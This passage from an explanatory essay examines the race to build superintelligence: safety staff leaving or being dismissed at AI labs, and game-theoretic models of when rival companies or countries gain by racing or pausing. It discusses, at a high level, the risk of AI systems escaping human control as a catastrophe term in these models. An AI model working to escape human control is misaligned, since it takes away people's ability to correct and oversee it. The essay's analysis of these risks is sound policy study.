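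OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the punishment fitted the offence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a person can break a rule about confidential material while trying to make AI safer. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", as had 329 other people at OpenAI, including the chief scientist, so the signature does little to explain the dismissal.

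Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. A researcher who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong can't be sure which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe. In Granovetter's terms, this raises people's thresholds. The three said they feared the company's communications about their case had already discouraged open disagreement.

In 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks. The Hill quotes their complaint that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. Later that year, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI.

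### Whether careful people should leave

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, published an appeal on 8 October to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" (Bengio, 2026). He told them that they should leave the leading AI companies if they put safety first. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work at these companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model.

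Bengio also said that for years he believed the dangers were remote and that other people would solve them in time. He now thinks he believed this because he wanted to go on with work he loved, and he suspects that employees may be making the same mistake. This is a useful warning for anyone who earns a large salary by staying, but it can't show whether their reasons for staying are good. Bengio has a motive too, since he is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build AI that stays under human control.

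According to Benton, many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the same trap for whole companies, since a company that stops alone gives the lead to whichever rival worries least.

The strength of this reason for staying depends on what would happen to the job if the researcher left. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safety researcher's work inside a company reduces risk by 10 units.

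| After she leaves | Value of the work inside | Loss from her leaving |
|---|---|---|
| An equally careful but less able person takes over | 7 | 3 |
| Nobody takes over | 0 | 10 |
| A careless person takes over and approves unsafe launches | −5 | 15 |

If she could do work worth 6 at METR or LawZero, she should leave in the first case and stay in the other two. She therefore can't justify staying just by saying that someone else would take the job. If her successor would be able and careful, that is a reason to leave, because the company would lose little and the outside organisation would gain. But for someone like Coxon, whose work made models more capable, leaving does the most good if nobody takes over.

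Bengio would probably dispute the figure of 10. If her work also helps the company release models sooner, the true figure might be 2 or even negative, and leaving would look much better. The shelving of Astra is evidence against this, because a safety test stopped the launch. But Robinson was close to these decisions for years and still concluded that OpenAI was not careful enough.

People who stay can also tell outsiders what is happening. Hubinger's reply to Coxon carried weight because he was still responsible for the work he was describing. Benton left partly because he thinks the public can't see what goes on inside AI companies, and he wants independent evaluators to change that. But evaluators need insiders who will talk to them. If every safety-minded employee took Bengio's advice, METR would have fewer people to ask. Staying also becomes less valuable if companies dismiss staff for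 talking to METR.

Employees who leave and employees who stay may be more useful together than either group admits. Coxon's resignation drew attention that an internal memo could not have, and colleagues who had stayed then confirmed what he said. This depended on some employees leaving while others stayed.

### Whether companies replace the people who leave

OpenAI has twice disbanded a safety team around the time a senior member resigned. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led a team working on how to control superintelligence, resigned and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its work across other teams. Later that year it disbanded a team that studied whether the world was ready for AGI, as the team's senior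 adviser, Miles Brundage, resigned. When OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks, it appointed a replacement, but he later left the role too.

These cases fit the second row of the table better than the third. They support the claim that safety staff are hard to replace, but they also support Bengio's argument, since a company that closes its safety team may not have given it much influence. All three cases are from OpenAI, and other companies may behave differently.

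The evidence suggests that companies can find replacements for most other jobs. In 2024, after several safety researchers had quit, Platformer wrote that jobs at OpenAI were still highly sought after. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* reports that the day before Coxon resigned, Matt Clifford, who had written the British government's AI plan, announced that he would step down as chair of a government research agency after taking a full-time job at Anthropic. Clifford had taken the job before Coxon's posts appeared, so his move shows that Anthropic was hiring, but not whether the posts put other people off.

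Coxon said that Anthropic's employees receive their first shares after six months, whereas American technology companies have traditionally made new staff wait a year. A shorter wait helps attract staff, so this is slight evidence that Anthropic has to compete for them. It also lets employees who have doubts leave sooner and still keep some shares.

Many people who leave one AI company join another, and so stay in the race. Leike went to Anthropic, and the July letter lists him under that company. Coxon had also moved there from OpenAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by people who had quit OpenAI. It has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two, and it has become one of OpenAI's strongest competitors.

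## When two rivals gain by racing and when by stopping

Coxon thinks many people at Anthropic stay because they don't trust anyone else to build superintelligence first. Governments reason similarly about each other. Whether they are right depends on what one side would gain by building superintelligence after the other had stopped.

### The case for racing

In a 2024 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument that a safety treaty between the United States and China is fanciful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, quotes the essay at length. Aschenbrenner argued that any government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would therefore have a strong reason to break the treaty and would expect the other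 to break it too. He implied that climate treaties had gone badly, even though he considered climate a dramatically easier problem.

Hunter Ash, whom the post also quotes, argued in 2026 that nuclear weapons are a poor model for an agreement on AI. A country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and fear of retaliation keeps both sides from firing first. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is equivalent to firing it, and a country that holds back cannot retaliate when its rival switches a system on. Ash concluded that holding back makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of doom "well north of 50%".

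This view has powerful supporters. Donald Trump has said that "America is going to win" the AI race, according to *Please don't win the AI race*. Dario Amodei has described chip export controls as essential to an American victory over China, as Boris Babic and Brian Wong noted in Fortune (2026). Amodei has since called for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible because a country with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

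In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the assumptions behind racing before arguing against it. These assumptions are that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate everyone else), that a rival with that advantage would be a grave threat, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need advanced models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down also slows safety research. This last point is serious because if a pause also stopped safety research, the catastrophe probability p would be as high at the end of the pause as at the beginning.

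*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, puts the argument into a formal model. Two countries each choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of disaster. A careful country has a less than even chance, x, of beating an accelerating one.

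Here are one country's payoffs with illustrative values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 20%.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **I am careful** | 60 | 36 − c |
| **I accelerate** | 84 − c | 60 − c |

Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 24. If c is 10, a country gets 74 by accelerating alone and 60 if both are careful, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, and two careful countries have no reason to change. The general rule is that the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when

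(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The RAND report gives the condition under which the race would be a prisoner's dilemma but, despite its title, doesn't show that the race is one. It puts no figures on the prize or the risk. It also assumes that once one country accelerates, the other can do so without adding any danger, which is why accelerating is always the best reply to an accelerating rival. If the second country's haste caused more than 24 of additional harm in this example, it would do better to stay careful even after its rival accelerated. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption would alter the strategies.

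### How large the risk has to be

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has objected to the arms-race picture for years. In an arms race, a country benefits from going faster, even if that is bad for the world. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, denies that this is clearly true of AI. She compares AI developers to chess champions playing hard where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions' determination doesn't show that they will gain anything by winning, and likewise the companies' haste is no evidence that haste is in their interest.

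*Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that AGI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma, but it allows one exception. A rival that races alone gets the prize only if its AI stays under control, and racing makes that less likely. If the rival expects to lose control, racing alone is worth less to it, and the game moves towards a stag hunt.

In the August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Ikaxas, a philosophy teacher, works out when two rivals gain by racing and when by stopping. Let W be the value of winning with a superintelligence that stays under control, L the value of losing to a rival who has one, and D the value of a catastrophe. L and D are negative, and both sides get 0 if neither builds a superintelligence. If both try to build one, each has an equal chance of finishing first. The first system built determines the outcome for both sides, and p is the same whoever builds it.

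| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **I pause** | 0 | (1 − p)L + pD |
| **I build** | (1 − p)W + pD | (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD |

If the rival pauses, building is a gamble between victory and catastrophe. It is worth less than pausing when (1 − p)W + pD is below 0, which means when

p > W / (W + |D|).

Above that value of p, mutual pause is an equilibrium. Mutual building is also an equilibrium for any p below 1, because if one rival builds, the risk of catastrophe is already there, and the other would only give up its chance to win by pausing.

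If W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The last column is calculated from the model using the stag hunt formula at the beginning of this reference. Ikaxas does not report it.

| p | Both pause | I build alone | Both build | I pause alone | Trust needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | No amount is enough |
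| 11% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | 90% |
| 20% | 0 | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 50% | 0 | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | 11% |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer whose rival has stopped does better by building than by stopping too. At 20% it is a stag hunt, because building would leave that developer worse off.

Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the crossover falls to 1%. Ikaxas compares the situation to the early worry that an atomic bomb test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. If the physicists had calculated a high enough chance of that, no country would have wanted to test a bomb, even if all the others had promised not to.

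### How much trust a pause needs

A stag hunt allows a stable pause but doesn't guarantee one. With L = −W, a player should pause only if the chance q that the rival will also pause satisfies

q > (1 − p)W / (p|D|).

At a p of 20%, someone who is 44% sure that the rival will stop can reasonably stop too. At 11%, just above the crossover, they have to be about 90% sure. Ikaxas argues that a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is certain the other will stop, and that the hard part is providing that assurance. This is true in the model, but just above the crossover even a small doubt would end the pause.

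The required trust also depends heavily on how bad a rival thinks a catastrophe would be. Ikaxas notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. If p were exactly 10% and they thought a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, they would be at the crossover and would need 100% trust. If they thought it 99 times as bad, 9% trust would be enough.

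Ash worried about how terrible losing would be. Ikaxas points out that L does not appear in the formula for the crossover, so fear of losing, however great, cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But L does affect how much trust a pause needs. If p is 20%, a player has to be 44% sure that the rival will pause when losing is worth −1, and 71% sure when it is worth −5. Ash is therefore wrong about which game it is, but has a good reason to expect the players to end up in its worse equilibrium.

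### When pausing doesn't mean giving up

In this model, a country that pauses alone can never win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each of its two states some chance of reaching superintelligence first even if it pauses, putting safety ahead of speed. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has none. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom see at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

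Their other inputs are the gap in ability between the states, how much more the winner gets than the loser, how uncertain the route to superintelligence is, and the cost C of losing control. C is a multiple of the value of a safe win, so a C of 3 means losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

Two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause. When there is little uncertainty, a state that breaks the pause raises its chance to 82%, but the system it wins with may escape control. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following thresholds for equal rivals.

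| Conditions | C at which mutual pause becomes stable | C at which pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Below the first threshold, both states race. Between the two thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where each does better by pausing only if the other pauses too. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. Above the second threshold, each state pauses whatever the other does. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because racing is then less likely to determine who wins.

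A gap between the states can lead one to pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both behaved the same way, again with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty. The leader would pause even against a racing rival once C reached about 1.4, because it is likely to win without taking risks. The state behind would keep racing until C reached about 3.6, because racing while the leader pauses could raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. So if both states put C at 2, the safer leader stops and the weaker state keeps racing, which puts everybody's survival at risk. An American lead over China might therefore make America more willing to slow down and China less willing.

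These thresholds look much lower than those in Ikaxas's model. At a p of 15%, mutual pause becomes stable in Ikaxas's model only when a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good, compared with 1.6 times for equal rivals here. The main reason is that Ikaxas values a mutual pause at 0 for each side, while Roussel and colleagues value it at half a safe victory. They use the word "moratorium", but they model slow and perfectly safe development in which somebody still wins. Their result applies less to a ban that lasts until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe, which the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025. Two of the paper's seven authors work with that institute.

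The paper also argues that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. It cites opinion polls, open letters, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. These are good evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence of what governments would give up. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay on the same model, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk.

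### How much the winner would really gain

All these models depend on the size of the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that finishing first would bring domination. Advanced AI might let a country overpower a rival with today's systems, but not a rival whose systems were only slightly worse than its own. If AI had thirty levels of ability, a country might need to be at level 30 while its rival was at level 15 to dominate it. Such a lead would be hard to keep, because state hackers can steal models. On a five-level security scale, people generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3, and resisting the most capable states would take level 4 or 5. A country that saw itself losing could also sabotage or bomb its rival's data centres.

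A smaller prize makes stopping easier. If the prize W were 0.5 instead of 1 in Ikaxas's model, the crossover would fall from 10% to about 5%. Losing would also be less frightening, since the loser could catch up.

The most serious objection is that AI might start improving itself so quickly that a lead of a few weeks became overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid improvement would also raise the risk that nobody controls the result. Both points could be true. W and p would then rise together, and a rival would gain by racing only if the prize grew faster than the danger.

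They also think racers underestimate p. The dangers they list are losing control of AI, deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival from finishing, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If these five dangers were independent and each had a 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 14%. Making AI do what its designers intend would remove only the first. Racing also leaves less time for safety work, since a developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to study each model before replacing it.

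They present the argument as a series of changes to a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers show only which outcomes a country prefers.

| | Both hold back | I race alone | Both race | I hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change makes a mutual race worse, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. After the second, racing is still at least as good as stopping, whatever the rival does. Only the third change, which raises the payoff for holding back together from 3 to 5, gives a country a positive reason to stop when its rival does. The conclusion therefore depends on the claim that cooperation would bring large benefits, which is the hardest part to check in advance. But the table also understates their case, because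 if racing can destroy the racer, the danger should lower the payoff for racing alone as well as for racing together. Ikaxas's model lowers both payoffs, which produces a stag hunt without assuming that cooperation brings any benefits of its own.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), by contrast, grant in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that this makes racing self-defeating, because a state that cares about survival has strong reason to attack first if it sees that its rival is about to gain such an advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. The nuclear race had already brought two rivals close to war. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, according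 to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

A risk of war can change the game even for someone who has little fear of losing control. At a p of 5%, building alone is worth 0.5 in Ikaxas's model. Suppose that either rival might provoke a war by building superintelligence, and that a war would be worth −6. Once the chance of war passed about 8%, building alone would be worth less than mutual pause, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt.

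This is a problem for people who favour racing. If the advantage is small, there is little to race for, and if it is overwhelming, the other side may fight to prevent it. Racing could still make sense to a government that expected to finish in secret or thought its rival would not dare to attack. But a government can't safely assume either when the project needs enormous data centres and the rival has nuclear weapons.

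Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states deter one another by explicitly threatening, and being ready, to sabotage any project that aims at superintelligence. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), America and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does best by sabotaging the other, so both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence would help. It could give safety research more time, but it might also start a war if one side wrongly believed the other was close to finishing. It would also become less effective as better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres.

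Katzke and Futerman warn that a race would undermine liberal democracy, in addition to risking war and loss of control. A government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or consent could use the winning system against them. This would harm the winning country's public more than its leaders, so the citizens of both countries might prefer a mutual pause while each government preferred to win alone. A model that treats a country as one player with one set of payoffs can't represent a conflict between its citizens and its government.

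### If the second system is dangerous too

Ikaxas assumes that the first superintelligence prevents any other from doing harm, so a country whose rival is building one has nothing to lose by building one too. But the winner might fail to stop the loser, who could then finish a second system that also escapes control.

Suppose each system independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe. If both sides build and p is 20%, the total risk is 36%, because both systems are safe only 64% of the time. Building when the rival builds is then worth 36% of −9, or −3.24. Pausing while the rival builds is still worth −2.60, so it is the better choice even though it means losing the race. With these payoffs, pausing is best whatever the rival does once p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

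This is the extreme case. If there were only a 50% chance that the second system would be finished and able to do such harm, the figure would rise to about 22%, and at 20% the game would still be a stag hunt. Ikaxas mentions this possibility in reply to a reader and says the boundary depends on how likely the loser's AI is to cause doom. A country that is sure its rival will race therefore has to ask whether racing too would replace a dangerous system or add another one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what such a country should do, because they don't think any rival is certain to race whatever happens.

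### When the two sides disagree about the danger

So far both players have used the same p, but real governments and companies may not. Suppose America puts p at 20% and China puts it at 5%, with the other payoffs as before. America would stop if China did, but China would build either way, so America would build too. A pause requires both players to put p above the crossover.

Two players can fail to stop even when they agree about the risk, if neither knows that the other agrees. Suppose both put p at 20%, but each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other shares its fear. Each expects a less worried rival to build regardless. Trust can then be no higher than 40%, which is below the 44% they need, so both build. Public statements could help if they were believable. Ikaxas notes that Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech, but adds that an outsider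 can't easily tell what to make of it.

The disagreement is more awkward when each side trusts itself but not the other. In an earlier article for Time, Grace described the fear that if a safer laboratory pauses, the future might belong to a more reckless one. Suppose each developer thinks p would be 5% if it won and 30% if its rival won. Each then expects 0.50 from building alone, −1.45 if both build and −3.40 from pausing alone, so both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the true figure is 30% for both, building alone is worth −2, and either would be better off stopping with the other.

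Coxon's account of Anthropic fits this pattern. One developer may well be more careful than another, which gives it a real argument for going first. But two rivals can't each be safer than the other, so if both believe they are, at least one is wrong. Competing may also make a developer less careful, which would weaken its argument for going first.

It is unclear whether both countries are racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they were not, pointing to modest government investment, researchers who moved freely between countries, and the many leading models that anyone could download. They also cited work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence that China was racing to build AGI. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* similarly said that Chinese policy mostly aims to spread cheap models through industry. But Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach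 superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment, and in 2026 Ferguson described a race between two superpowers as already under way.

If a rival hasn't yet committed to racing, racing against it may push it to start. A Chinese government that sees America racing has more reason to think that holding back is hopeless. Restraint could have the opposite effect, and Ikaxas, in *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*, proposes to argue that one company's pause could lead others to pause too. The models above can't capture these effects because their players choose simultaneously and can't respond to each other's choices.

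### If victory is worth as much as survival

The 10% crossover also depends on catastrophe being nine times as bad as victory is good. Ikaxas considers this ratio conservative, since a catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control and probably extinction. Most people would probably agree that no triumph over a rival country is worth a substantial chance of everyone's death.

However, decision-makers act on their own view of this ratio. A reader of the post objected that a winner might use the resources of the reachable universe for whatever they value, which could make W larger than |D|. If W were three times |D|, the crossover would be 75%. A leader who hoped that superintelligence would save them from old age might also value victory very highly. The reader thought few real decision-makers reason about the reachable universe, and Ikaxas replied that government officials mostly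 don't take longer lives into account, though the heads of AI companies might. The founders of these companies may therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma while most of their employees and fellow citizens are in a stag hunt.

The crossover also depends on the value of stopping, which the model sets at 0, as if nothing happened during a pause. If delayed medicine and growth made a mutual pause worth −0.5, the crossover would rise from 10% to 15%. If researchers used the pause to make superintelligence safer and both sides expected to share the benefits, it might be worth +0.5, and the crossover would fall to 5%. Much of the disagreement about whether a pause is in anyone's interest is about what people would do during it.

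### As the finish gets closer

Countries decide again each year how fast to go, and RAND's second model lets each respond to what the other did before. In each round there is some chance that AGI arrives and the game ends. Until then, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI.

Suppose the two countries agree to be careful, and that if either breaks the agreement, both accelerate from then on. With the earlier figures and c at 10, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that each country earns 3 per round while both are careful and 2 while both accelerate, and that a country accelerating alone earns 5. Cheating gains a country something now but loses it the better returns of all the later rounds, so with these illustrative numbers the agreement holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 40%.

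Above 40%, each country does better by breaking the agreement, because the punishment would last too few rounds to outweigh the gain. An agreement that had worked for years could therefore fail shortly before AGI arrived, when caution mattered most. This danger is much smaller if both countries think the risk is high. With c at 40 instead of 10, they would keep the agreement even if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the next round.

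## Races with many developers

Two-player tables leave out much of the actual race. The May 2026 proposal for a walkout had to cover seven companies in two countries, some of them months behind the leaders. Each company decides whether to continue and how much care to take, and can change course when it sees what the others do. Models that include these features produce quite different results for how much harm one holdout can do.

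### Trading safety for speed

Most of this modelling goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013; journal version 2016). In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Whatever precautions the losers took, the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

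A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the other teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The number μ measures how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, this extra point rarely changes the winner, but if μ is 0.5, a reckless team can beat a much more able one.

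Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

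| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can reduce the danger when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

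Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, teams that know nobody's ability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. When abilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to be careless enough to keep the second team from overtaking it. Its safety level is the gap in ability between the two teams divided by their enmity, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Publishing everyone's ability can still be safer than letting each team know only its own, if ability matters little and enmity is low.

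This result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also let luck affect the outcome. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, and that states compete less when they learn they are far apart but harder when they learn they are close. The warning against openness therefore applies mainly to a close race that a tiny lead would settle.

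In the original model, a holdout does limited damage at first. Suppose five teams race with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, none of them knows anyone's ability, and four take every precaution. A selfish fifth team does best by cutting its safety level to about 0.7. This raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35% and the risk of disaster from zero to about 10%. Most of the danger comes from the other teams' response, since the risk reaches 60% once all five have adjusted to one another.

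### How the number of companies changes the risk

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI arrives sooner but is more dangerous.

They also find that building AGI is worth the risk to a firm only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value of building AGI is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that staying out would not spare a firm the catastrophe, which is also why both rivals keep building in Ikaxas's model. An executive can therefore sincerely warn about AI, ask for regulation and still build it as fast as possible.

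The critical number also matters for policy, because giving each firm more computing power always speeds up AGI but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three developers. Lone refusals look more useful in this model than in most, because if one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals slow down too.

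*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how far companies would slow down. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of leading the market, and a catastrophe at any company ruins them all.

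| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from the AI Futures Project. Because the 75% is an assumption, the differences between the rows are more informative than the levels. If three racing companies face a 25% risk instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

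Each company races harder as more companies join, because its own haste adds a smaller share of the total danger and it has more rivals whose customers it could win. This assumes that five companies are no more dangerous than two if they all go at the same speed. If each new company instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

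Suppose one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06% by itself. The other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Gan doesn't report what happens if two companies obey the rule and one holds out. But if the holdout kept its research at 50%, the risk would be about 39% under the model's formula. The holdout would undo roughly half of the rule's benefit, because in this model each company's danger adds to the total.

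Safety requirements that don't limit speed reduce risk less than one might expect. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that if every company raised its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, they would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would still fall, but only to 54%.

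Gan's other remedy is for all companies to publish their capability findings at once. No company could then get ahead, so each would choose the slow pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues worried about a different kind of openness, in which teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use their rivals' work. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some results, and foreign developers could use whatever was published.

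### Two firms that can respond to each other

In all these models, developers choose once. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while watching each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily, more slowly than AI does at full speed, and determines how capable an AI can safely be. No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good, and the risk rises or stays the same as the gap grows.

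A firm's profits grow at rate α when it develops at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does. Safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. If the risk is the same at any distance above the safe level, what the firms do depends on whether that risk is above or below two boundaries:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

For example, let α be 10% a year, β 6% and g one half. The firms' profits grow by 4% a year if both race and by 2% if both keep to the safe level. Racing together is therefore more profitable if its risk is below 2% a year. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 5 percentage points of its own growth, so slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5% a year.

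| Yearly risk above the safe level | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing |
| 2% to 5% | Racing, or both keeping to the safe level |
| Above 5% | Both keeping to the safe level, while all-out racing is unstable |

The middle row is a stag hunt, like the one above the crossover in the two-player tables. The top row is more disturbing, because both firms would still rather race at a risk of 1.9% a year, which gives about a 17% chance of disaster within ten years. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, since each firm gets what it prefers. The harm falls on everybody else, because the firms in this model count only their lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms cared about wider losses.

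When the risk is high enough, the firms hold back without government intervention. If they are level, both advance only as fast as safety does. If one is ahead, it waits for the other to catch up before they continue together. In the middle range, they can also rely on the same threat as in RAND's repeated game, that any breach starts a permanent race. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

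However, if AI is already far above the safe level, a pause means a long wait with the danger still present, and the leader may prefer to race and keep its lead. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because the firms give up less growth. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example would fall from 2% and 5% to 0.8% and 2%.

Fudenberg and Koh also allow for the gap between a company's internal and released models. A firm that cheats can race unseen until its next release, and has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. In the example, with a discount rate of 6%, the firms can keep to a safe pace despite a delay of up to about nine years if the risk is 3% a year, but only about 20 months if it is 2.2%. AI companies grow much faster than the firms in the example. If every rate were ten times as high, those delays would shrink to about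 eleven months and two months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside the companies.

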